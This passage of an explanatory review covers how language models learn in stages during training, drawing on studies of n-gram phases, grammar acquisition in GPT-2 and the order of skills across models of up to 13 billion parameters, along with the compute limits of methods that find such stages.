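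The map connects the geometry of the loss to groups of inputs, which the single coefficient can't do. Its overall arrangement was similar across four models with different starting weights. The groups still needed names, however, so Wang and colleagues coloured the map by eight types of token they had defined beforehand.

### Short phrases first

The early stages of Hoogland and colleagues' model fit a pattern also seen in much larger models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the probability estimated from word counts in the training data.

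The models' predictions were closest at first to the overall frequency of each word, then to its frequency given the previous word, the previous two, and so on up to four. As the predictions came to match the frequencies based on longer sequences better, they matched those based on shorter ones less well, especially in the larger models. The small transformers that Varre and colleagues trained on artificial sequences passed through similar solutions.

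The pattern doesn't depend on the transformer design. Michaelov and colleagues also trained two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. From update 80 onwards, the predictions of all three kinds correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The pattern seems to depend more on the nature of text than on the details of the network.

These correlations rise and fall gradually and overlap, so they establish an order but don't show that the model changes suddenly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that samples from a language model with 165 million parameters stayed coherent over longer and longer stretches as training went on.

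### Sudden changes in grammar

The best-known abrupt change in grammar learning comes from masked language models, which learn to fill in words removed from a sentence. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns matching sentences' grammatical structure appeared during a brief drop in the loss. According to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, this internal structure then led the models to learn grammatical rules.

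Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for such changes in GPT-2 small, using about 450 checkpoints from each training run. They compared the model's predictions for pairs of unfinished sentences that need different continuations. For example, "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" should continue with a recipient, and "Toby accordingly goes to the" with a place. If the model gives the same probabilities in both cases, it has not yet learned the difference.

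Their measure of this difference is zero when the predictions are identical and grows smoothly as they diverge. Unlike exact-match accuracy, it can't make gradual improvement look like a jump.

The distinctions appeared in the same order in three runs with different random seeds:

| Distinction | Example | When the predictions began to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that need an object and verbs that don't | "astounded" and "fallen" | Before update 100 |
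| Verbs followed by different kinds of noun | "gave … to the" and "goes to the" | After update 100 |
| Sentences with and without a relative clause | "The person that they sold the land to" and "The person thinks that they sold the land to" | Around update 1,000 or later |

The model also learned verbs in groups, which is one of the closest parallels in language to the input classes of the arithmetic tasks. It began to distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 updates before it began to distinguish the verbs within each group. In a simple program that only counted which words occur with each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between the groups.

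The model learned relative clauses at different times for different groups of verbs. Learning typically started at update 950 for verbs like "speak" and "meet", but at update 1,900 for verbs like "give". The model therefore didn't learn relative clauses as a single rule that it could immediately apply to every verb.

The changes that Jian and Manning describe as abrupt were abrupt mainly in how they began. The difference between the "give" and "go" groups started to grow around update 300 but didn't peak until around update 3,000. An earlier study by Evanson and colleagues found a similar order but described the learning as gradual and parallel. That study used a different test of grammar, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

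The experiment also can't show why the stages come in this order. Relative clauses are more complex than the choice between "astounded" and "fallen", but the model may also get fewer useful examples of them. Jian and Manning leave this question open. The Collatz classes raise the same problem, because rarer endings also need more bits.

### The order of skills in larger models

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which ten models learned 91 small tasks. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeded 80 percent.

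All the models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by changing between upper and lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, and finally the harder and combined tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Across all pairs of models, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on very different data.

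In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task reached the threshold no earlier than any of its parts. In 19 it reached the threshold before one part did, and in three before both did. So the parts are often learned first, but a model doesn't always have to master them first, at least as the tests measure mastery.

The agreement between models was much weaker when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score. They argue that this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without having learned the task.

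Even the agreement at the fixed threshold doesn't show that the models learn in stages. If accuracy on every task rose gradually from the start, but faster on easy tasks, the easy tasks would still reach 80 percent first in every model. With only about 20 checkpoints per model, a sudden rise in accuracy would also look much like one that lasted for tens of billions of tokens.

Another result suggests that the order in which a model learns tasks is related to how it represents them. Liu and colleagues described each task by the model's average activations when it answered correctly. They predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar activations, without using any of its own scores. Across models, these predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation on average. Predictions from simple tasks alone were less accurate, so combined tasks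 have something in common beyond their parts.

### How large were the models?

The methods that search for unknown groups or stages have a much shorter reach than the tests of skills that researchers chose beforehand:

| Study | Largest language model (parameters) | What the researchers chose beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | 3 million | No classes |
| Michaud and colleagues | 19 million | The number of clusters |
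| Kangaslahti and colleagues | 40 million | The clustering settings |
| Jian and Manning | About 117 million | The grammatical distinctions |
| Michaelov and colleagues | 12 billion | The word counts for comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | 13 billion | The tasks |

The amount of computing required is a large part of the reason. To compare 10,000 tokens in a model with 19 million parameters, the gradient method must handle about 190 billion numbers, and a model with 13 billion parameters would need nearly 700 times as many. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and the directions in which the loss curves most. Random directions would take less computing and worked almost as well for carrying, but they found few of the late changes.

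For models with billions of parameters, the evidence therefore concerns the order in which they learn selected skills. The evidence that a search can find unexpected groups and determine when a model learns them comes from models hundreds of times smaller.
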